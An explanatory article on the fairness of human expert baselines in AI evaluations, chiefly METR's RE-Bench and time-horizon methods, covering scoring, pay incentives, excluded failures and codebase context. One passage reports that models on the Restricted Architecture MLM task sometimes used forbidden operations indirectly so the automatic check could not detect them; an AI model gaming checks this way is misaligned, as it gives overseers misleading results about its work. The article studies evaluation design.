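# How fair are human expert baselines in comparisons with AI research agents?

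## What RE-Bench compared and what it found

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task, which evaluators use as the standard for judging an AI system. Evaluators recruit people, called baseliners, to attempt the same tasks as the system, and record how well or how quickly the baseliners do. They need this comparison because a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of marking, is hard to interpret by itself.

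AI benchmark scores are hard to interpret without a human baseline, as results in the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), illustrate. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that AI systems solved 35.5 per cent of the problems in BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Stanford HAI's *Science* (2026) reports a similar score, 38.8 per cent, for the best AI system on PaperArena, a benchmark of scientific research tasks. But the human standard is 97 per cent on BigCodeBench, while experts with doctorates reached 83.5 per cent on PaperArena, so the AI systems achieved a little over a third of the human score on the first and almost half on the second. The experts' score also indicates that 100 per cent is not a realistic target on PaperArena, even for specialists. On BixBench, a set of bioinformatics analyses, frontier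 models achieve roughly 17 per cent, but readers can conclude very little from that without knowing what a working bioinformatician would score.

The way researchers build benchmarks adds to the problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, describes the usual life of a benchmark. Models do poorly at first, developers improve them, and scores eventually stop rising, either at 100 per cent or at a lower ceiling caused by errors in the questions. A score therefore depends on the benchmark's age as well as the system's ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), also from METR, adds that benchmark designers often keep the questions that current models fail. It cites HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.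 This selection biases any comparison with people against the models.

Most older benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, but AI research agents do longer tasks. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and write code over many steps. This software, which evaluators call a scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output, so the model can see the results and correct its work. Both agents and people may do better or worse depending on how long they work. Any comparison between them therefore needs a time budget, which is the total working time allowed for a task, in one attempt or divided among several.

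RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) compares human experts with AI agents on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit, released it in 2024. Rein told AXRP that METR concentrates on software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research because some of the catastrophic risks that concern it most depend on what AI can do in these fields.

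AI developers also use the benchmark. Google DeepMind runs it on new Gemini models to judge whether they could automate or accelerate AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that because RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress meaningfully. This argument depends on what counts as a low score, and the human results are the obvious reference point.

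### The seven tasks

In each task, the participant tries to improve one number as much as possible. Kwa and colleagues group the tasks by the kind of number. It is runtime in two tasks and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in three. In the last two it is a success rate: the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins in one, and the share of programming problems that a model solves in the other.

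| What the participant optimises | Task | Assignment | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script as fast as possible without changing its behaviour | Logarithm of the time the script takes on 1,000 data points |
| Runtime | Optimize a Kernel | Write a custom graphics-processor program that computes running totals (a prefix sum) | Logarithm of the time taken on 100 billion random inputs |
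| Loss | Fix Embedding | Restore a language model whose embeddings sit in scrambled order | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) on a standard collection of web text |
| Loss | Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best balance of model size and training steps for a large training run, using only much smaller runs | Loss achieved with the chosen settings plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Loss | Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without division or exponentiation | Logarithm of (loss − 1.5) on the same web text |
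| Win rate | Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into an effective chatbot | Average share of wins against two other versions of the model, with a third model as judge |
| Problems solved | Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve competition problems in the programming language Rust | Share solved out of 175 unseen problems |

The tasks differ a good deal. In Fix Embedding, as Rein describes it, the participant can train the damaged model further or analyse it to work out how somebody scrambled its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent pieces of text. This requires some intuition about how neural networks work. The Scaling Law Experiment requires extrapolation. The participant may run experiments of less than 10¹⁶ computing operations and has to predict the best settings for a run of 5 × 10¹⁷, at least fifty times as large. Optimize a Kernel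 is closer to conventional programming. Rein estimates that machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do decently well on tasks of this sort.

Code in each of the seven task environments scores the work automatically, and no human judges it. This makes people and agents easy to compare, but solutions can satisfy the scoring code while breaking the rules. In Restricted Architecture MLM, for instance, models sometimes use forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the automatic check cannot detect, although Kwa and colleagues judge that this does not meaningfully affect their results.

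Agents can usually see their score while they work, as Joel Becker, one of the benchmark's developers, and a co-author explain in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* on the blog joelbkr. The Scaling Law Experiment is an exception because the agent cannot see how good its prediction is. Visible scores matter for the comparison because an agent that makes many attempts can tell which to keep.

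### From a faster script to a score

In Optimize LLM Foundry, for example, the participant receives a working script that fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains an existing model further on new data. The script takes 300 seconds to run, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The participant must shorten this time without changing the resulting model, so training less is not a valid solution. The participant repeatedly times the script, finds the slowest steps, rewrites them and checks the resulting model. The scoring function takes the logarithm of the final runtime.

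Because of the logarithm, the improvement in score depends on the proportion of time saved. Cutting the time from 300 seconds to 150 improves the score as much as cutting it from 100 to 50. Somebody who has already found the easy improvements can therefore still gain a good deal by saving a few more seconds.

Seconds, losses and percentages cannot go into one average as they stand. Each task therefore has two fixed points: the score *y*ₛ of a valid but poor starting solution, which the participant receives, and the score *y*ᵣ of a reference solution, which the author of the task wrote. A raw score *y* becomes

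normalised score = (*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ)

The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. A participant who beats the reference solution scores above 1, and one who makes the starting solution worse scores below 0.

For the fine-tuning script, Google DeepMind reports a runtime of 94 seconds for the human reference solution. On the logarithmic scale, 300 seconds scores 0, 94 seconds scores 1, and 168 seconds scores 0.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from February 2026, reduced the runtime to 47 seconds, which scores about 1.6. Google DeepMind calls this result double the human-normalised baseline score, which fits the ratio of the two runtimes, 94 to 47, better than it fits the formula.

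The reference solution and the human baseline are different standards. A task's author writes the reference solution, knowing the task in advance and without being tested. The baseliners were new to the task and worked against the clock, and their scores can fall anywhere on the scale. An agent with a normalised score of 1 has matched the reference solution, but whether it has matched the experts depends on what they scored in the time they had. Google DeepMind therefore reports the human results separately, taking them from METR's original study.

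### The human side

Kwa and colleagues reused METR's human results for a different purpose and describe in an appendix how METR had obtained them. The baseliners were skilled professionals working as outside contractors. METR drew them from the same pool it used for HCAST, its larger suite of software tasks, and paid them under the same scheme. They had a fixed limit of eight hours per task and were told to get the highest score they could. The paper lists seven tasks, although its description of the baselines mentions six.

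The instruction sets RE-Bench apart from HCAST, where METR gave the baseliners a target score and recorded how long they took to reach it. A RE-Bench baseline is instead a score after a given length of time, which makes it possible to compare humans and AI agents at different time budgets.

RE-Bench baseliners also had access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues caution may have biased the human scores upwards. The scores therefore reflect how experts performed with whatever help they chose to take from the AI tools of the time, rather than how they would have performed alone.

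Kwa and colleagues wanted to estimate the time horizon of AI models, meaning the human completion time of tasks that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. They therefore needed a clear line between success and failure on every task. For RE-Bench, they took the average score of baseliners who had worked between seven and nine hours, and counted an agent as successful if it reached that average. Unless all the experts performed alike, some of them fell below that line, so an agent that "fails" a task may still have done better than several of the experts.

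### The result

Whether the AI systems or the human experts scored higher depended on the time budget. According to Stanford HAI, the top AI systems scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI systems at 32 hours. Stanford HAI also reports that agents already matched human expertise in selected tasks, such as writing kernels in Triton, a language for programming graphics processors, and that they delivered results faster and at lower cost.

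METR did not foresee how far additional attempts would raise the agents' scores. Becker and the co-author recall on joelbkr that the team had expected the tasks to be far too hard for the models of the day, such as OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the first results showed scores rising steadily with more attempts, the team assumed that the curves would soon flatten, but they never quite did as more data came in.

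The headline comparison at 32 hours calls for caution because the scores need not come from single attempts of that length. The baseliners had a limit of eight hours, so the human score must combine several attempts and cannot show what one person achieves in four working days. Four eight-hour attempts would add up to 32 hours. The ag, too, can reach that total through shorter attempts. In Google DeepMind's later runs, which follow the original study's procedure, an agent makes 16 attempts of two hours each, and on most tasks only the highest score counts, a scoring rule called best-of-k.

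Stanford HAI's figures are also ratios. If they refer to normalised scores, as seems likely, their size depends heavily on where the scale has its zero, and "four times" at the short budget need not be a bigger difference than "twice" at the long one. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the experts average 0.1 after two hours and the agents 0.4. The agents lead by four to one, which on the fine-tuning task would be the difference between a script that takes about 267 seconds and one that takes about 189. If the experts reach 1.0 at the long budget and the agents 0.5, the ratio is only two to one, but the gap in points is larger, and the runtimes are 94 seconds and 168. A low human score after two hours may simply mean that most people had not yet improved on the solution they were given.

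The figures also describe AI systems from 2024, and agents have improved greatly since then. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had an average normalised score of 1.04 on RE-Bench, and Google DeepMind reports 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later, so on average both models did better than the reference solutions. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company left out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access, and it used the human scores from METR's original study. An agent from late 2025 was therefore compared with experts who had used tools from 2024 or earlier. Google DeepMind placed even the score of 1.27 below its alert threshold, the level at which it would suspect that a model is close to a dangerous capability in AI research. The company evidently does not consider matching a human solution on these tasks sufficient reason for alarm.

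METR has since run a pilot study that compares people using two different AI models, with no group working without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes how METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active human time to shorten the runtime of a fine-tuning script, the same type of task as Optimize LLM Foundry. Those with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight.

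Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's broader assessment from the same month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress appears to be fastest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). RE-Bench is scored automatically, so it tests the kind of task agents do best. Their recent scores on it are strong evidence about engineering with a clear numerical target, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a researcher's work.

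The 2024 reversal may reflect a real difference in skill. On this reading, agents know the standard techniques and write code quickly, so they soon have a respectable solution but then run short of good ideas, while people start slowly, learn from their own experiments and keep improving. This has some support, since a single agent attempt typically levels off over time, according to joelbkr. Alternatively, the reversal may be largely a product of the comparison's design: which experts were chosen, what they were paid, what knowledge and tools they brought, how hours were counted and how repeated attempts were scored. When evaluators change these arrangements, people should keep their advantage at long time budgets if skill explains the reversal, but the crossover should move or disappear if design does.

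## Who the experts are and what they are paid to do

METR found most of its baseliners through its employees' professional networks. In *Against the METR graph*, an essay critical of METR's human baselines, Witkin reports that 140 people made 563 attempts for HCAST, and that they typically had more than three years of experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues report that the baseliners averaged about five years of relevant experience and that a majority had attended a top-100 university. METR used the same pool for RE-Bench.

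The baseliners are probably better than the average programmer, but METR (2026) concedes in a January note that top engineers, such as the staff of AI laboratories, would be faster. This matters particularly for RE-Bench, because all its tasks are in machine learning and METR's machine-learning baseliners had less experience than its software engineers. Witkin points out that on HCAST, METR also sometimes gave people tasks that only loosely matched their specialism. If the same happened on RE-Bench, it lowered the human score further.

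METR looks for people with a reasonable amount of expertise in the relevant field, which is a looser standard than the word "expert" suggests. Rein explained on AXRP that results from people chosen at random would mean little, because they would never do such work in real life.

Baseliners worked on the same software platform as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. On HCAST, METR threw out attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. These checks are justified, but they lower the human score compared with an unsupervised test. RE-Bench allowed AI tools, which pushes its human scores up.

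### Hourly pay and bonuses

Witkin reports that baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25 to $150 an hour. Each baseliner who completed a task received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on it. The fastest to finish also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

Witkin argues that this scheme rewarded slow work. Baseliners who took longer were paid for more hours, and only one person per task could win the speed bonus. If people did slow down, METR's human times are too long, which makes agents look more capable than they are.

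To see when this objection holds, suppose the hourly rate is $80 and baseliners spend an average of three hours on the task.

| Baseliner | Hours | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Speed bonus | Total | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes fastest | 1.5 | $120 | $120 | $240 | $480 | $320 |
| Finishes in average time | 3 | $240 | $120 | – | $360 | $120 |
| Finishes slowly | 6 | $480 | $120 | – | $600 | $100 |
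| Gives up | 1 | $80 | – | – | $80 | $80 |

The slow finisher earns the most from this task but the least per hour of the three who complete it. Working slowly therefore earns a contractor more only if METR has no other task to offer. Kwa and colleagues describe contractors moving on to other tasks where they expected to earn more, so other tasks were usually available. This weakens Witkin's objection but doesn't remove it, because a contractor with no hope of finishing first gives up only $20 an hour by taking six hours instead of three, which is a weak reason to hurry.

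The same scheme encouraged people to give up. Suppose a baseliner is stuck after two hours and sees a 10 per cent chance of finishing within another four. Staying adds an expected bonus of $12, or $3 an hour. Switching to a new task with the same bonus and a 70 per cent chance of success within three hours adds $84, or $28 an hour. Baseliners also have a reason to guess quickly, because a correct guess earns the bonus immediately and a wrong one loses them little. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge both effects and explain that METR designed the payments to collect as many successful attempts as possible. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises the same concern and adds that METR effectively cut most attempts off at eight hours.

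### Reaching a target or maximising a score

HCAST instructs baseliners to reach a target score quickly, which produces a time for each successful attempt but no result for an abandoned one. RE-Bench instructs them to maximise a score in eight hours, which produces a score for every attempt, so a baseliner who struggles stays in the data and lowers the average.

RE-Bench's instruction removes most of the reason to guess or quit, but it also leaves baseliners without a target, so HCAST's bonus for reaching a target quickly has no obvious equivalent. Kwa and colleagues say that the incentives were the same as on HCAST, but they do not explain how METR adapted the bonus. If most of the pay was hourly, a baseliner with a respectable solution after five hours had little financial reason to push through boredom or fatigue, which do not affect an agent, to look for a better one.

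Weak incentives of this kind cannot explain why the humans led at long time budgets, because such incentives would lower the human score most at those budgets. Better-paid baseliners would probably have led by more.

Kwa and colleagues excluded people who stopped well before the eight hours were up when they set the pass mark for agents on RE-Bench. This makes the mark too high if those people were stuck, and too low if they stopped because they already had an excellent solution.

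### The time-horizon formula

METR uses the human results to calculate the time horizon of each agent. It gives every task a length *t*. For HCAST tasks this is normally the typical time of the baseliners who succeeded, and for RE-Bench tasks it is eight hours. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

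probability of success = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The values of *h* and *β* come from the agent's own successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. For example, an agent with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1 has an 80 per cent chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50 per cent chance at two hours and a 20 per cent chance at eight.

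METR combines several human times into one task length by taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean to limit the influence of the few people who take far longer than the rest. According to METR's January note, ordinary averages would be about 25 per cent higher.

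The formula depends only on the difference between log *h* and log *t*. If METR hired people who were twice as fast at everything, every *t* would halve and so would every agent's time horizon, even though no agent had changed. Horizons would still grow at the same rate, because they would halve for old and new models alike.

### The attempts METR left out

Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful HCAST attempts out of about 460. The rest include failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden tools, and attempts at tasks outside the subset they used, so the 62 per cent they kept is only a rough guide to how often people succeeded. In their main text, they report 558 attempts for HCAST and RE-Bench together, with the same 286 successes. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

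METR ignored failed human attempts partly because it could not afford enough attempts to work out how the chance of success on each task rises with time. It also thought that many failures had causes that do not apply to AI models. Some baseliners lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps because they were interrupted or lost interest.

But leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose four people attempt a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and two give up after five hours. METR would record a length of three hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. If the two who gave up would have needed 8 and 12 hours, the geometric mean for all four is about 5.4 hours. An agent that completes the task gets credit for three hours of human work, although the task takes this group more than five on average. This bias works against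 the AI systems, whereas the slow work that Witkin suspects would favour them.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, argues that different engineers succeeded at different tasks, so the recorded human times represent the better performers on each task. A typical engineer would not match those times across the whole suite.

Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can use failed attempts. If somebody gives up after five hours, it treats the attempt as evidence that this person needed more than five hours. Rein told AXRP that this would be desirable but would require more people per task. The method also assumes that those who stopped would have finished eventually, which is plausible for somebody who was making slow progress but much less so for somebody who did not understand the problem. An attempt that ended after 20 minutes because another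 task paid better provides almost no evidence of how long that person would have needed.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a more basic objection to counting only the people who succeed at a task. People who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as others take to multiply 67 by 34 by hand. The two tasks are then equally long by METR's measure, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires, because models already solve problems that few people can solve but still fail at longer, more ordinary work.

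METR's selection of tasks also favours people. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that each task had been completed by at least one person, sometimes a member of METR's staff whose time they did not count. The suite therefore excludes tasks that an agent could do but no available person could.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners by fitting the same kind of curve to their successes and failures. It came to about 1.5 hours, although one would expect about eight, since METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme, and they warn against comparing it directly with the figures for models. Such a comparison would imply that OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes in the same paper, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

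*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives more weight to the human failures by comparing the success rates of agents and baseliners at each task length, rather than finding the length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50 per cent. GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon is 2.3 hours, but on this comparison it was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours and less reliable on longer ones. The fitted human success rate at 16 hours is only 22 per cent, so requiring 50 per cent holds an AI system to a higher standard than METR's baseliners met.

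The comparison depends on how accurate the human curve is. Using the measured success rates, the post forecast that AI would exceed human reliability at every task length in September 2026. Assuming that people could complete 80 per cent of 16-hour tasks moved the forecast to April 2027. If skilled people failed because they couldn't do the tasks, METR's fixed 50 per cent threshold is too strict a test. If they failed mostly because the pay rewarded quitting, the human curve is too low and agents pass it too easily. METR could find out by paying a new group to persist.

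### How much the human times change the results

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much these choices matter. METR's calculation treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis allows for failed attempts, the small number of people per task, and tasks where METR had to estimate a time because nobody had succeeded.

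Counting failed human attempts raises AI time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so an increase of this size would bring it to between roughly 6 hours 10 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes. This change is substantial, but it falls within METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for that model, which runs from under two hours to over twenty.

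The choice of people could matter more. ErnestScribbler finds that a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.5, the horizon could then be anywhere from about two hours to eleven. Such an error would arise if METR's pool were consistently slower or faster than the people it is supposed to represent. A spread of this size is realistic, because METR (2026) estimates in a March note on modelling choices that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length.

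The March note also identifies a bias in the opposite direction to the one from failed attempts. When measurements are noisy, the tasks with the longest recorded times will include some where the baseliners happened to be slow, so METR has probably overestimated the length of many of its longest tasks. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the strongest models by about 30 per cent, though anything from no reduction to 60 per cent remains plausible. The analysis does not yet account for baseliners who failed. More human attempts at long tasks would help with both problems, but METR acknowledges in its January note that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline.

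The trend is much more reliable than the individual horizons. The doubling time of AI horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, as the formula predicts for errors that affect all tasks alike.

An error that grows with task length could still change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. Correcting this would raise the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones, so AI progress would be faster than METR reports. This cannot be tested with the available data, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed. Witkin expects the reverse, that specialists with the right background would finish the long tasks much sooner, which would make progress slower than METR reports.

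Even accurate human times would not increase steadily with difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because of how people spend their time on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

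### The average expert and the best one

Suppose five experts and one agent try to speed up the RE-Bench fine-tuning script, which takes 300 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution. Their results are invented, but the scores follow the benchmark's formula.

| Participant | Final runtime | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 59 seconds | 1.4 |
| Expert B | 94 seconds | 1.0 |
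| Agent | 106 seconds | 0.9 |
| Expert C | 133 seconds | 0.7 |
| Expert D | 168 seconds | 0.5 |
| Expert E | 238 seconds | 0.2 |

The median expert scores 0.7 and the average is 0.76, so the agent beats the typical expert by either measure. But it clearly loses to Expert A, whose script takes little more than half as long. If the evaluators had recruited two more people as good as A and B in place of D and E, the median would have risen to 1.0 and the agent would have fallen below it with the same solution.

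The best expert in a comparison is only the best of those who took part, so this standard depends on how many people the evaluators recruit and is less stable than the median. The chance that a random sample includes somebody from the top tenth of the profession is 41 per cent for a sample of five and 88 per cent for a sample of twenty.

The right human standard depends on the claim. A company choosing between an agent and a contractor for a job should compare the agent with typical contractors, including those who fail. METR's pool is reasonably close to that standard if the company's contractors would face similar incentives. For claims about accelerating research at leading AI laboratories, the standard should be the people who do that research. METR's contractors are probably too weak a standard here, even ignoring laboratory staff's familiarity with their own code and tools. A claim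 that AI has surpassed human ability requires a deliberate search for the strongest people in the field. For a claim about the speed of progress, almost any group will do if its members are equally suited to short and long tasks.

According to METR's March note, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt on three RE-Bench tasks and in 86 per cent of attempts on the scaling-law task. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded half the time or less on each. Because the pass mark is based on the baseliners' average, these results show that Opus 4.6 consistently reaches that average on these tasks, but not whether it beats the best baseliners.

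The choice of experts also affects when they overtake the agents. If an agent quickly reaches a score of 0.5 and stays there, experts who gain 0.1 an hour overtake it after five hours, and experts who improve twice as fast overtake it after two and a half. A stronger pool of experts would therefore have shortened the period in which the agents led.

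## What the experts know beforehand and which tools they may use

Two equally skilled people can get very different results on the same task if one of them already knows the code. Three kinds of familiarity matter when evaluators compare people with agents. Familiarity with the field means knowing general techniques, such as how to train a language model or find the slow parts of a program. Familiarity with the codebase is one form of context, which is knowledge of a particular codebase, tool or organisation that is not in the task description. Familiarity with the test environment means knowing how the evaluators' platform works and how to submit an answer.

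Kwa and colleagues illustrate context with the example of a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package. The maintainer can guess the cause from earlier bugs, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. An outside engineer of equal skill has to find all of this out.

### What agents know at the start

Agents have very broad knowledge of the field from training. When METR gave contractors some of its own programming work, they often did not know the tools and techniques involved. Some had to look up what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data) or remind themselves how bootstrapping works (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data). The models consistently knew such things. Evaluators have no reason to correct for this breadth, because it is part of what makes agents useful, but it puts baseliners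 at a disadvantage on any task outside their specialism.

Part of agents' familiarity with the test environment also comes from training, and early models had little of it. GPT-3 failed to write commands in the format its scaffold required, even after a reminder, and GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line at a time, using a separate command for each. The later o1-preview edited files without difficulty.

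Kwa and colleagues ran most models with a basic scaffold, the software that runs a model's commands, but they gave o1-preview and o1 different ones because these models seemed to struggle with tools. With o1's scaffold, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model then rates each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average rating. METR developed its scaffolds on separate practice tasks and did not adapt them to individual HCAST or RE-Bench tasks, so they suit this type of test in general.

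METR's baseliners had to learn the platform as they went. According to Witkin's figures, they made about four attempts each on HCAST, so many of them probably knew the platform by their later attempts.

Knowledge of the codebase is harder to give to either the experts or the agents. RE-Bench mostly avoids this problem by giving every participant a small, self-contained piece of starting code. Most professional programming happens in large codebases that the programmer already knows, and METR ran a small experiment to measure how much that familiarity matters.

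### The experiment on METR's own repository

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues (bug reports and requests for changes) that METR's staff had to resolve in a code repository they used for their work. METR recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and gave the same issues to outside contractors and to the AI models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models had not seen the issues in training.

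The maintainers marked the solutions by hand, as they would when reviewing a colleague's work. A solution scored 1 if they could add it to the codebase as it stood, 0.75 if it had only small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first and 0 if it needed a fundamental rewrite. METR split one issue into two, making six tasks, and has contractor times for four of them.

| Piece of work | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
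|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a step that fails because a folder is missing | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Add reweighting to a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the divided issue (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

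The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The missing folder is the clearest case because both solutions were fully correct, and the maintainer took 5 minutes while the contractor took 81. On the statistical procedure, the contractor's solution still needed changes after 113 minutes, so the ratio of 5.5 is too low.

Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the agents' results better than the maintainers' times did. For example, o1's time horizon in the same paper is about 39 minutes. With an illustrative slope *β* of 1, the time-horizon formula predicts that o1 would succeed on roughly 83 per cent of attempts at these four pieces of work if the maintainers' times measure their length, and roughly 31 per cent if the contractors' times do. o1's average score was 0.43, which is much closer to 31 per cent, although the scores include partial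 credit and so are not quite success rates.

However, the evidence is thin, because four tasks with one contractor time each are too few to separate the effect of context from the speed of the particular contractors. The individual results also fit neither prediction well, since o1 did very well on two tasks and scored zero on the other two. The comments in ten files took the maintainers under five minutes, but the three models never completed them in about 30 attempts.

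Agents and contractors also had different difficulties. Lack of tool knowledge held back the contractors but not the models, which had difficulty with the amount of surrounding code they had to take into account. Similar success rates therefore do not mean that an agent works like a newly arrived contractor.

### How the cost of missing context grows

The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers. These differences are fairly close together, as one would expect if an outsider needs a little over an hour to get to know the code and then works at roughly a normal pace. This suggests that the contractors' disadvantage is closer to a fixed delay than to a multiplier, which is how it looks in the ratios. A fixed delay of 80 minutes would make a five-minute job take 17 times as long, but an eight-hour job only a sixth longer.

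Larger jobs usually involve more of the codebase, so the time lost to learning the code probably grows somewhat with the length of the task. Still, the 5-to-18-fold ratio should not be applied to RE-Bench, partly because its starting code is much easier to learn than a working repository. Any time the baseliners spent learning it would have hurt them most at short time budgets.

Leaving out the time experts need to learn a codebase can distort the measured trend in AI progress as well as the level. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the codebase. METR's contractors took longer than these estimates, especially on the easiest issues. Weaker models solve mainly the easy issues, so the estimates make their time horizons look too short and later progress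 look too fast. Kwa and colleagues suggest this may be why time horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

### Comparing agents with employees

Whether missing context makes a comparison unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A contractor new to a codebase is a fair baseline for an agent that is also new to it. But a company that wants to know whether an agent could take over an employee's work has to compare the agent with that employee, with all they have learned on the job. Kwa and colleagues note that junior software engineers often take weeks to contribute anything of economic value.

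Recent agents still fall short of this higher standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of its employees. Employees know what their colleagues want and how they will use the result. This context probably explains part of the shortfall, but a lack of skill could produce the same outcome.

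Context also affects how well people judge solutions. In METR's repository experiment, different maintainers' marks for the same solutions had correlations of 88 to 91 per cent, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for contractors' marks. Automatic tests can miss things that maintainers care about. According to METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. RE-Bench's numerical scores are more consistent than human marks, but they don't measure qualities such as whether a colleague could understand and maintain the faster script.

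Agents can also acquire context as they work, but in early 2025 they often did not look for it. On one HCAST task, the instructions mentioned a local file that explained how to use a programming interface. Even the agents that succeeded typically began by guessing the commands and read the file only after an error. Giving humans and agents the same documents therefore may not give them the same context, because they may use the documents very differently.

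### Time spent on instructions and recall

Baseliners also lose time on tasks that need little context. In the recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, baseliners spent much of their shorter attempts on instructions and submission. They also spent over 25 per cent of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (redirecting network traffic from one address to another).

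Evaluators should remove the overhead of working out how to submit an answer, since it depends on the platform and has nothing to do with engineering skill. METR removed most of it for its very short tasks, which take seconds. Its employees did these tasks in a purpose-built web application, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. On longer tasks, evaluators could achieve much the same by giving each baseliner a practice task first.

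Reading the task's instructions is different, because agents have to do it too and understanding a problem is part of solving it. Agents read much faster than people, which alone could decide who finishes first on a ten-minute task. On an eight-hour task, however, five minutes of reading is about 1 per cent of the time.

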